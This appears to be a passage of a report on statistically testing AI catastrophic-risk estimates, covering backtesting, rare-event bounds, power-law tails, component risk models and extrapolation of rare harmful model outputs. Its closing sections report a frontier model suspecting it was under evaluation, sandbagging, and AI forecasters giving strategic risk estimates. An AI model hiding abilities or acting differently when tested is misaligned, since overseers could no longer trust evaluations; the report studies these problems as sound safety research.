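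Testing an ES forecast without a VaR forecast is difficult. Wang, Wang and Ziegel proved that no bet of this kind based only on the loss and the ES forecast can work for all distributions. Counting losses above the ES forecast doesn't solve the problem, because the worst losses can grow without becoming more frequent. Wang and Yu instead calculate the total for every VaR that is plausible under a standard model of changing volatility, and use the lowest total. This favors the bank, so the test takes longer to detect understated risk. Its guarantee also now depends on the volatility model.

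### How many days the tests need

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated how long e-backtesting takes to detect different errors. The table lists the number of trading days needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 99% level, with the $3.50 threshold. The fat-tailed losses follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles the distribution of many financial returns.

| Error in the bank's forecasts | Normal losses | Fat-tailed losses |
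|---|---:|---:|
| VaR and ES both 50% too low | 46 | 100 |
| VaR and ES both 20% too low | 384 | 1,371 |
| VaR and ES both 10% too low | 1,708 | More than 6,000 |
| VaR correct, gap between VaR and ES half its true size | 3,670 | 4,406 |

A backtest can detect a large error within months, but it can miss a 10% error in fat-tailed losses for more than 24 years. The error in the last row takes so long to detect partly because it is small. For normal losses, halving the gap between VaR and ES makes ES only about 6% too low. ES was meant to expose this kind of error, where the bank estimates the start of the tail correctly but underestimates the losses beyond it.

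The confidence level matters even more. Only days with losses above VaR contain evidence that the forecast is too low, and they become rarer as the level rises. Oestmann and Dickhaus derived a formula for the number of days needed when the VaR is correct and the losses have the shape that makes detection easiest. If the forecast gap is half its true size, the formula gives 339 days at the 95% level, 1,811 at 99% and 18,124 at 99.9%. Letting the regulator stop as soon as the total reaches the threshold reduces these to 216, 1,137 and 12,139 days, the last of which is about 49 years of trading. The number of days needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−α) and roughly quadruples when the error is half as large.

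Those figures are for favourable cases. Oestmann and Dickhaus also prove that no number of days guarantees a good chance of detection for every distribution. For any length of record, they construct losses that equal the VaR forecast on almost every day and are enormous on the rest. The enormous losses are so rare that the record will probably contain none, yet they make the true ES many times the forecast. A regulator can rule out such cases only by making an assumption about the tail that the record can't confirm.

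### Conditions behind the tests

The tests need many forecasts, each with its own outcome. Daily forecasts produce the 250 observations of the Basel test in a year, but forecasts of annual losses would take 250 years. The tests also need bad outcomes to be fairly frequent. At the 99% level, a bank has two or three exceptions a year even when its model is accurate, and nearly all the evidence comes from these ordinary bad days.

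The observations must also be reasonably independent. The error rates in the Basel guidance are calculated on the assumption that an exception on one day does not make another more likely. According to the older guidance, a sudden change in markets can cause several exceptions, which are weaker evidence about the model than the same number of unrelated ones. The bank's business must also stay similar enough for last year's forecasts to be evidence about this year's model. The hypothetical result helps by holding positions fixed for a day.

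Finally, backtesting requires a record of actual losses. A bank values its positions every evening, so it knows how much money each desk made or lost. No one keeps a comparable daily record of harm from AI models. Victims may not report a cyberattack, and investigators who do learn of it may never find out whether the attackers used a model, which one, or how much less damage they would have done without it.

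## How much evidence a backtest of rare AI harm would need

Even a complete record of the disasters caused by AI systems would probably contain no cases of the harms that most worry governments, and the absence of cases is weak evidence that the probability of those harms is small.

### Years without a disaster

If a system has the same probability p of causing a disaster every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

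(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A regulator would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to support a claim that an AI system meets the upper British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year. Counting days instead of years doesn't help, because the daily limit is 365 times lower. In either unit, the record has to be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have caused about three disasters on average.

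Choosing between two estimates takes less time, but still far too much. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 99.0% if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 90.4% if it is 1%, so ten such years favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 330 such years. A single disaster favours the higher estimate by a factor of ten, which cancels the evidence from about 250 years without one. E-backtesting has the same asymmetry. One disaster can be enough to reject a forecast that is far too low, but only after the harm that the threshold was meant to prevent.

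A regulator could pool the records of several companies. Ten developers with ten harm-free years each provide 100 system-years, which gives an upper bound of about 3% per system per year. But this bound holds only if the systems' risks are equal and independent. If the ten systems share a flaw and always fail together, the record contains only ten independent years, and the upper bound is 26%.

### The same problem in aircraft software

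Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

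Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior information, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. Such an observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini still think such a requirement can be reasonable, even if nobody can verify that a system meets it, because at one failure per billion hours a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

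Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on one program and found that testers would have to remove 23 faults before it met the aircraft requirement, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

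Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. An aircraft can run three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and follow the majority. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their modest failure rates to get a tiny one. But suppose two versions fail together once every ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably miss this, and an engineer who took the lack of joint failures as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability about 300-fold. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The calculation for ten AI developers also assumes independence, but their models have much more in common than programs by separate teams, since they are built with similar methods and much of the same data.

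Testers can sometimes work faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a million years of operation can be tested in 16 days. But a popular AI model answers so many requests that testing 30,000 years' worth of them would require an operation far larger than the service itself. The tests would also have to reproduce what attackers do with the answers.

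A developer might point instead to its record of safe releases. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n+1)/(n+2). After ten safe models, that observer would put the chance that the next one is unsafe at one in 12, far above a limit of one in 10,000.

Regulators responded by requiring less reliability from the software or by not setting a numerical target. British nuclear guidelines did not allow a plant's safety analysis to assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Civil aviation guidance relied on good development practice instead of a numerical requirement for software errors, because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them.

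### What prior knowledge can add

Other evidence can reduce the amount of operation needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can largely determine the result. The conservative method requires only a belief that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief is least favourable to the car.

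Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a maker of self-driving cars needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its cars are as safe as human drivers. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars meet a design goal of being 100 times safer than humans, the conservative method requires 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. The method cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, however many miles the cars drive.

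The same formula helps much less with AI catastrophes. If the claim is a yearly risk below one in 10,000, and an assessor is already 90% confident that the risk is at most one in a million, the number of quiet years needed falls from 30,000 to about 7,500. An assessor with ten quiet years could reach 95% confidence only if they started at 94.995%. Almost all the confidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of the separate parts of the risk estimate.

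Zhao and colleagues also warn that the least favourable prior for a confidence bound on the risk differs from the one for the average risk, and that using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. This matters for the choice of risk measure, because expected harm, and ES when harm is rare, depend on the average risk. With the same 90% confidence and ten quiet years, the average yearly risk could still be as high as about 0.37%, or one in 270. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt. If the disaster would kill a million people, expected harm could be about 3,700 deaths a year, even though the assessor thinks it is 90% likely to be one death or less.

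Aviation regulators also limit how much they need to know at any one time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes certification as a way of "bootstrapping" confidence. When a new type of aircraft enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights are safe, they are evidence that the next six months, with a larger fleet, will be safe too. Staged releases of AI models follow similar logic and limit the harm from faults that show up early. But the method requires strong initial confidence and a product that stays the same from one stage to the next.

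### Obstacles that more years would not remove

AI models change over time. If a developer replaces a model after one year without an incident, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the model's yearly probability of an incident was at most 95%. To use the records of earlier models, the regulator must assume something about how the new model's risk compares with theirs. In the self-driving example, suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that a new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Developers of frontier models will often be less confident than that, since each new model is meant to do things its predecessor couldn't, and some of those things may be dangerous.

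Testing the new model in a laboratory is only a partial substitute. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a model's behaviour there gives little certainty about its behaviour in other settings. At a meeting on AI thresholds held by the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, some participants replied to such worries that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were being discussed. This is a fair argument for setting thresholds early, but a weaker one for expecting a long enough record to accumulate, because frontier models, unlike reactors, don't run for decades.

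Marginal risk, the risk a model adds, poses a different problem because nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. This doesn't matter if no disasters occur, since the model can't have added any. But suppose attacks that cause over $1 billion in damage would happen about once every two years without AI, and a model raises their frequency by 10%. Even if the regulator knew the original rate exactly and it never changed, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about 1,300 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Investigators can try to establish what the model contributed to each attack, but then the backtest depends on their judgement about what the attackers could have done without it.

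When a safeguard works, it is also hard to tell whether harm would have occurred without it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that a safe outcome after a self-driving car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted. For a car, they can use speeds, distances and a few seconds of motion. If an AI company blocks a user who asks about pathogens, they would have to estimate what a person of unknown skill and intentions would have done over months of unobserved work.

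Companies may also change their safeguards in response to a forecast. If an analyst forecasts a 1% yearly risk and the company adds filters that reduce it to 0.1%, the years without harm that follow will make a correct forecast look too high. A low forecast could persuade the company to relax its filters, which would make a correct forecast look too low. Banks partly correct for this kind of problem by using the hypothetical result, which holds positions fixed. An AI analyst could likewise state which safeguards a forecast assumes, but a regulator could then check only the forecasts whose assumptions came true. The regulator could seldom check the most alarming forecasts, because they assume that nobody acts on the warning.

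Finally, a large enough catastrophe would end the record. A scoring rule may impose a huge penalty on a forecaster who understated the risk, but only if someone survives to apply it. No record that can be scored will include a disaster that killed everyone, so the lower forecast of that risk will always score better. Survivors would see no extinction whether the yearly risk had been 0.1% or 1%, so it is doubtful that years without extinction are evidence about its risk. A smaller catastrophe might leave the regulator in place, but governments would probably withdraw or restrict the systems responsible, and the record of those systems would stop at one event.

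### Severity and power laws

So far the unknown has been how often disasters happen. Their size is a separate problem, and a record with many disasters might not solve it. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, which in its simplest form, the Pareto distribution, is

P(L > x) = (m/x)<sup>a</sup> for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest loss counted and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Incidents with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths then contribute as much to the average as those with 1,000 to 10,000, and so does every further tenfold step. With no upper limit on losses the sum never stops growing, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite for any smaller a, and finite only if a is greater than 1.

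Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected published estimates of the exponent, which are 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both nuclear accidents and cyber risks, and below 1 for pandemic deaths. War deaths also fit models with an infinite mean, while returns on financial assets typically have a finite one. No comparable data exist for frontier AI. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law, based on a model in which an AI system jumps to a harmful state once some parameter passes a critical value. But the result depends on assumptions about how that parameter varies, and the paper doesn't specify what the parameter would be in a real system. The estimates for pandemics and cyber losses are better grounds for concern, because pandemics and cyberattacks are two of the main ways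 AI might cause a catastrophe.

An exponent slightly above 1 is nearly as troublesome as one below it. With an exponent of 1.1, the largest 1 in 1,000 incidents account for 53% of the average harm. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and its average would then be less than half the true figure. To reduce the share of harm that it could easily miss in this way to 10%, the record would need about 100 billion incidents. With an exponent of 5, which is more like trading losses, the largest 1 in 1,000 incidents would account for only 0.4% of the average.

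If the exponent is below 1, more data make the sample average larger instead of more accurate. At 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average about 2.7 times as high. A finite average so far doesn't rule this out, because every finite record has a finite average. Estimating the exponent also takes many large losses. From 20 incidents, an estimate of 1.1 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.6, so an analyst wouldn't know whether the true mean was finite.

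Banks have met this problem in operational losses, which come from events such as fraud and system failures. A study of data collected by the Basel Committee put the exponent between 0.7 and 1.2 in eight lines of business, and below 1 in six of them. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examined the consequences for banks' models of these losses. Regulators later stopped accepting such models for capital rules. If one line of business has an infinite mean loss, the mean for the whole bank is infinite, and so is ES at every level. An AI regulator who added up several kinds of harm would have the same problem if just one of them, such as pandemics, had an infinite mean.

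VaR remains finite, but adding the VaRs of separate systems becomes even less safe. Chen and Wang mention the Lévy distribution, a power law with an exponent of 0.5, for which the sum of two independent losses has the same distribution as four times one of them. If two systems with independent losses of this kind each have a 99% VaR of 1,000 deaths, the pair has a 99% VaR of 4,000, twice the sum of their separate VaRs.

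### A cap at the world's population

Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so their true mean is finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) show in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that if every recorded loss is far below this cap, the data look the same as data from an uncapped power law, and the sample average is still "essentially useless". They propose stretching the loss scale so that the cap moves to infinity while losses far below it barely change. The analyst fits a power law to the stretched data, then reverses the transformation to calculate the mean, VaR and ES of the capped losses. The results are finite, but the mean and ES depend on the cap the analyst uses.

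The table illustrates this with the number of deaths in a single incident, given that it happens and kills at least 1,000 people. For simplicity, it treats any loss above the cap as equal to the cap. Taleb and Cirillo's smoother method would reduce the highest mean from 390,000 to about 350,000. The lower cap, 80 million deaths, might represent a belief that governments would always contain a disaster before it killed more than 1% of humanity.

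| Tail exponent | 99% VaR, either cap | Mean, cap of 80 million | Mean, cap of 8 billion | 99% ES, cap of 80 million | 99% ES, cap of 8 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 720,000 | 96,000 | 390,000 | 8.2 million | 37.6 million |
| 1.0 | 100,000 | 12,300 | 16,900 | 768,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.3 | 34,600 | 4,220 | 4,300 | 138,000 | 147,000 |

With an exponent of 0.7, raising the cap from 80 million to 8 billion multiplies both the mean and ES by more than four, and no one could tell from a record of smaller incidents which cap was right. Lowering the exponent from 1.3 to 0.7 has a larger effect, multiplying ES by about 250 under the higher cap, and 20 incidents would be too few to tell the two values apart with any confidence.

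### Is VaR better off?

In the table, VaR does not depend on the cap and varies much less with the exponent than ES does. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) finds that, for Pareto models, N observations generally can't support an estimate of ES for a tail with probability below some constant divided by N. Expected harm and expectiles share this weakness because both depend on the mean.

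But the rarity of disasters makes VaR hard to backtest too. Saying that the yearly 99% VaR is zero means that the chance of any harm in a year is at most 1%, and supporting that takes about 300 years without harm. At 99.9%, it takes about 3,000. Changing models, unobserved counterfactuals and safeguards that respond to forecasts also make this probability harder to estimate. They affect VaR, exceedance probability, expected harm and ES, but not the worst case, which is the only measure that needs no probability estimate.

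Suppose a system has run unchanged for 100 years without an incident, so that the upper bound on its yearly chance of an incident is about 3%. If incidents follow the power law in the first row of the table, with the cap of 8 billion, the 99% VaR for a year lies between zero and about 4,800 deaths, and the 99% ES lies between zero and about 1.2 million. The range for VaR is narrower only because VaR leaves out the largest incidents. A regulator who chose VaR for its narrower range would have a figure below 5,000 deaths, even though one in every hundred incidents would kill at least 720,000 people.

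## Testing the parts of an AI risk estimate

Nobody can score a forecast of a rare catastrophe soon enough for the score to be useful. But analysts usually calculate such a forecast from component estimates, such as how often criminals attempt an attack and how often an AI model helps them, and a regulator can check some of these within weeks. Accurate components are a reason to trust the forecast, provided the calculation that combines them is also right.

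### The structure of a quantitative risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure developed at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The analyst picks a scenario, such as a ransomware gang attacking a small company, and multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

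The chance of success is itself the product of the chances that an attacker completes each step, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. The analyst estimates these factors once for a world without AI and again for attackers with access to a model of a given ability. The difference between the two resulting risk estimates is the marginal risk. The analyst describes the model's ability by naming the hardest task it can solve in a standard test of hacking skills, then asks experts what attackers could do with such a model.

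For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The analyst turns the answers into probability distributions and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws one value for each factor and multiplies the values together.

The result is a distribution of expected harm rather than actual harm, so its spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average year but not the variation from one year to the next. Suppose that 20 gangs each make five attempts a year, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, each success costs $2 billion, and the experts are certain of all four figures. Every run of the simulation then gives $200 million, so its 99% quantile is also $200 million. But actual losses would be zero in about nine years out of ten and at least $2 billion in the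 rest. The 99% VaR of actual annual losses is $2 billion and the 99% ES is about $3 billion, so anyone who read these measures from the simulation would understate them at least tenfold.

To calculate VaR or ES, the analyst would need a second simulation inside the first to draw the attacks and losses of individual years. Murray and colleagues mention this as a possible extension. They say their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead proposes a network of linked variables that gives the probability of crossing a risk threshold, which is an exceedance probability if the threshold is an amount of harm.

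### Inputs with data and inputs without

The factors differ greatly in how much evidence anyone can collect about them.

| Input | Main evidence | Supply of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives harmful help | Asking it repeatedly | As many as the tester can pay for |
| Success at one step of an attack | Trials with volunteers | One per volunteer and task |
| Number of attackers and attempts | Reports from security companies | Many, but attackers hide them |
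| Harm per successful attack | Reports from victims and police | Many small losses, few large ones |
| Chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | Expert judgement | None so far |

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They found little data on how often each step succeeds, because attackers rarely reveal their failures. Nine cybersecurity experts therefore estimated AI's effect on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model prompted to play five different experts.

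The human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's.

The experts' stated uncertainty was not very reliable either. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's ought to give a wide range. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, averaging 0.38. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions.

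They also tested a reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him to check. He objected to all three. So a specialist can notice a number that conflicts with what the field believes, but this doesn't protect against a mistake the whole field shares.

The cyber risk models leave out the chance that an AI model's safeguards stop an attacker from using it. Murray and colleagues assumed unrestricted access because determined users could get around the safeguards of the time. Yet that chance is the easiest factor to measure, since a tester can put the same question to a model thousands of times.

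### Extrapolating to rare model behaviour

A company might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting, from the smaller set, what harmful behaviour the larger one will produce. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows some harmful behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

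Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. This is a value-at-risk at the level 1 − 1/n, taken over queries instead of years. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations in a sample, to argue that for large n

log(−log Q(n)) = c − d × log n,

where c and d are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

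Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−3</sup>. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst query in 10,000 should elicit the behavior about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

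Jones and colleagues could check such forecasts because they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. The baseline method, a log-normal model, fits a curve to all the test queries instead of only the worst ones. The paper reports average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

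| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 320 |

A model that fits ordinary queries well can evidently be useless for estimating the tail. The extreme-value method also underestimated the worst query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model, so it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

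The method's forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses involved probabilities too small to matter, since most of the tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. A smaller test counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

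These tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure the probability of rare harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the model repeatedly. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original model, the original model's probability of giving one is one in 10,000.

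They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them after 10,000 tries at each. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use. But estimates for many requests, combined with extreme value theory, predicted the average and worst-case harm on new requests.

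*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour from a model's answers alone, whereas altering a model requires access to its internals. Eshra and colleagues find queries that produce mildly bad behaviour, search near those for worse behaviour, and multiply the probabilities of the stages, so three stages with a 10% chance each give one in 1,000. They applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability that an answer exceeds a given length with as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of queries, which came from a mathematical formula and not from users, so they warn against reading the estimates as rates in deployment.

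After release, a company can check such forecasts quickly. If a model answers a billion queries a day, a behaviour with a one in a million chance per query will occur about 1,000 times a day. But this is a count of harmful answers, most of which never lead to harm.

### Forecasting precursors and incidents

Forecasters can also estimate the harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. The dashboard's main question is whether AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute asked its panel of human experts a similar question in May and June 2026.

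| Catastrophe occurs | AIRO, median of four models | Expert panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not reported |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Ten per cent of the population is about 800 million people, so even the smallest probability in the table, 0.01%, implies at least 80,000 expected deaths within a year and a 99% ES of at least eight million.

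Scoring will hardly help anyone judge that number. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0.01% and 1% differ by only 0.0001, although the forecasts imply a 100-fold difference in expected harm. Forecasting 51% instead of 50% for an ordinary event that doesn't happen worsens the score by about 100 times as much. A good average score therefore depends almost entirely on ordinary questions.

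This limits the institute's main argument for trusting the dashboard, which is that an AI model matched superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on the institute's ForecastBench test in July 2026. The result is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon enough to score. But checking that events given a 0.01% probability are that rare would take about 30,000 resolved questions, by the same arithmetic as for disaster-free years.

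The first forecast to resolve will be among the least informative, because almost every forecaster expects a quiet first year. The AIRO figures imply that the average yearly risk between late 2027 and the end of 2030 is about 14 times the risk in the first 12 months.

Forecasts of a catastrophe's observable precursors can be tested sooner than forecasts of the catastrophe itself. In September 2026, the AIRO models' median forecast for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, was 176 for March 2027. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. In March 2027, the institute can check the index forecast against the actual top score, but it can't yet check the factor of 1.42.

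*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an earlier study by the institute, has the same gap. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met benchmarks such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test. An evaluator can establish whether AI has met a benchmark, but the fivefold increase is the experts' judgement. If only epidemics of this size count, the increase also raises the 99% VaR from zero to over 100,000 deaths.

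### Comparing predictions with cyber incidents

Cyberattacks happen every day, so they offer the best chance to test a whole risk model against real events. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly figures showed no effect, Murray and colleagues would treat that as strong evidence against the model. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench test, each gang will carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both encrypt and steal a company's data. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice.

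Such a test is practical when events are frequent. Detecting a 10% rise in the rate of attacks takes roughly 650 attacks, whatever their size. That means 1,300 years of data for attacks that happen once every two years, but one year is enough for smaller attacks if they happen 650 times a year.

That calculation assumes that nothing else changes and that attacks are independent, but neither is true of cybercrime. The ransomware group Cl0p was known for double extortion but now increasingly just steals data, so the number of double-extortion attacks can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Models and defences also improve at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a trend to either.

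The records also have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a SaferAI workshop with 22 experts, where participants noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, up-to-date data on attacks without AI will also disappear. Experiments may then be the only way to measure the marginal risk.

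In an uplift study, researchers give some volunteers an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies begin, and think this may be the least noisy test available. The volunteers without a model serve as the baseline, which solves the baseline problem. But researchers can't recruit an intelligence agency to attack real targets, and they can't test models that don't exist yet.

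### From accurate parts to an accurate whole

The ransomware model multiplies ten factors. If each estimate is half the true value, the product is too low by a factor of 1,024. If each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about nine. Experts who share information and assumptions are likely to make errors in the same direction. The language model's low estimates of quantities in the ransomware scenario suggest that simulated experts do too.

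A risk estimate can be wrong even if each of its parts is accurate. Suppose an attack has five steps, and volunteers in separate experiments complete each one 50% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 3.1% chance of completing all five. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but the true chance of completing all five is 29.5%, more than nine times the estimate.

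Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. In the example, the right answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90% for attackers who had passed every earlier step. An uplift study would have to follow the same people through the whole attack to check these figures. Studies that recruit new volunteers for each step would find 50% at each step and seem to show that the experts were wrong.

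The number of possible links between factors grows quickly as a model adds factors. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors form ten pairs and ten form 45, and that most current models treat the factors as independent. Murray and colleagues leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks probably attract more criminals. Modelling every link would require more estimates, each with its own uncertainty.

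Accuracy on small events doesn't guarantee accuracy on large ones. A model could predict the yearly number of ransomware attacks on small companies very well and still be badly wrong about an attack that shuts down a national power grid, which would involve different attackers, defences and kinds of damage. This matters more for ES than for a count of incidents, because the largest events contribute most of ES. The extreme-value forecasts come closest to addressing this problem, since Jones and colleagues checked them on rarer events than those they were fitted to, but those events were still answers to queries.

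### Models that recognise a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a recent frontier model usually considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Testers can therefore no longer assume that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it, though the finding doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

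For the extrapolation method, this means test and deployment results may come from different distributions. In that case, more test queries would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The problem is probably worse for elaborate staged scenarios than for single questions, which can look the same in a test as in real use.

A model might also deliberately fail a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that sandbagging, or too little effort by the testers, would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and that the probability of either problem would affect the results more than any other input. Suppose a system's expected harm, based on tests, is one death a year, but there is a 10% chance that the tests missed an ability that would make it 1,000. The expected harm is then about 101 deaths a year, and better data on attackers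 or defences would barely change it.

Testing on real conversations is a partial remedy. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use, and OpenAI already estimates how often its models misbehave in simulated deployments. But Eshra and colleagues note that such direct estimates lose precision when the behaviour is very rare.

AIRO has a related weakness because its forecasters are the same kind of AI models whose risks they forecast. Jackson and colleagues warn that as these models become more capable and more aware of evaluations, their risk estimates could become biased or even strategic. They recommend combining the models' estimates with human judgement.

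### Validation without outcomes

Participants in the SaferAI workshop did not agree on how much validation is enough. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. The participants proposed two partial substitutes for this comparison.

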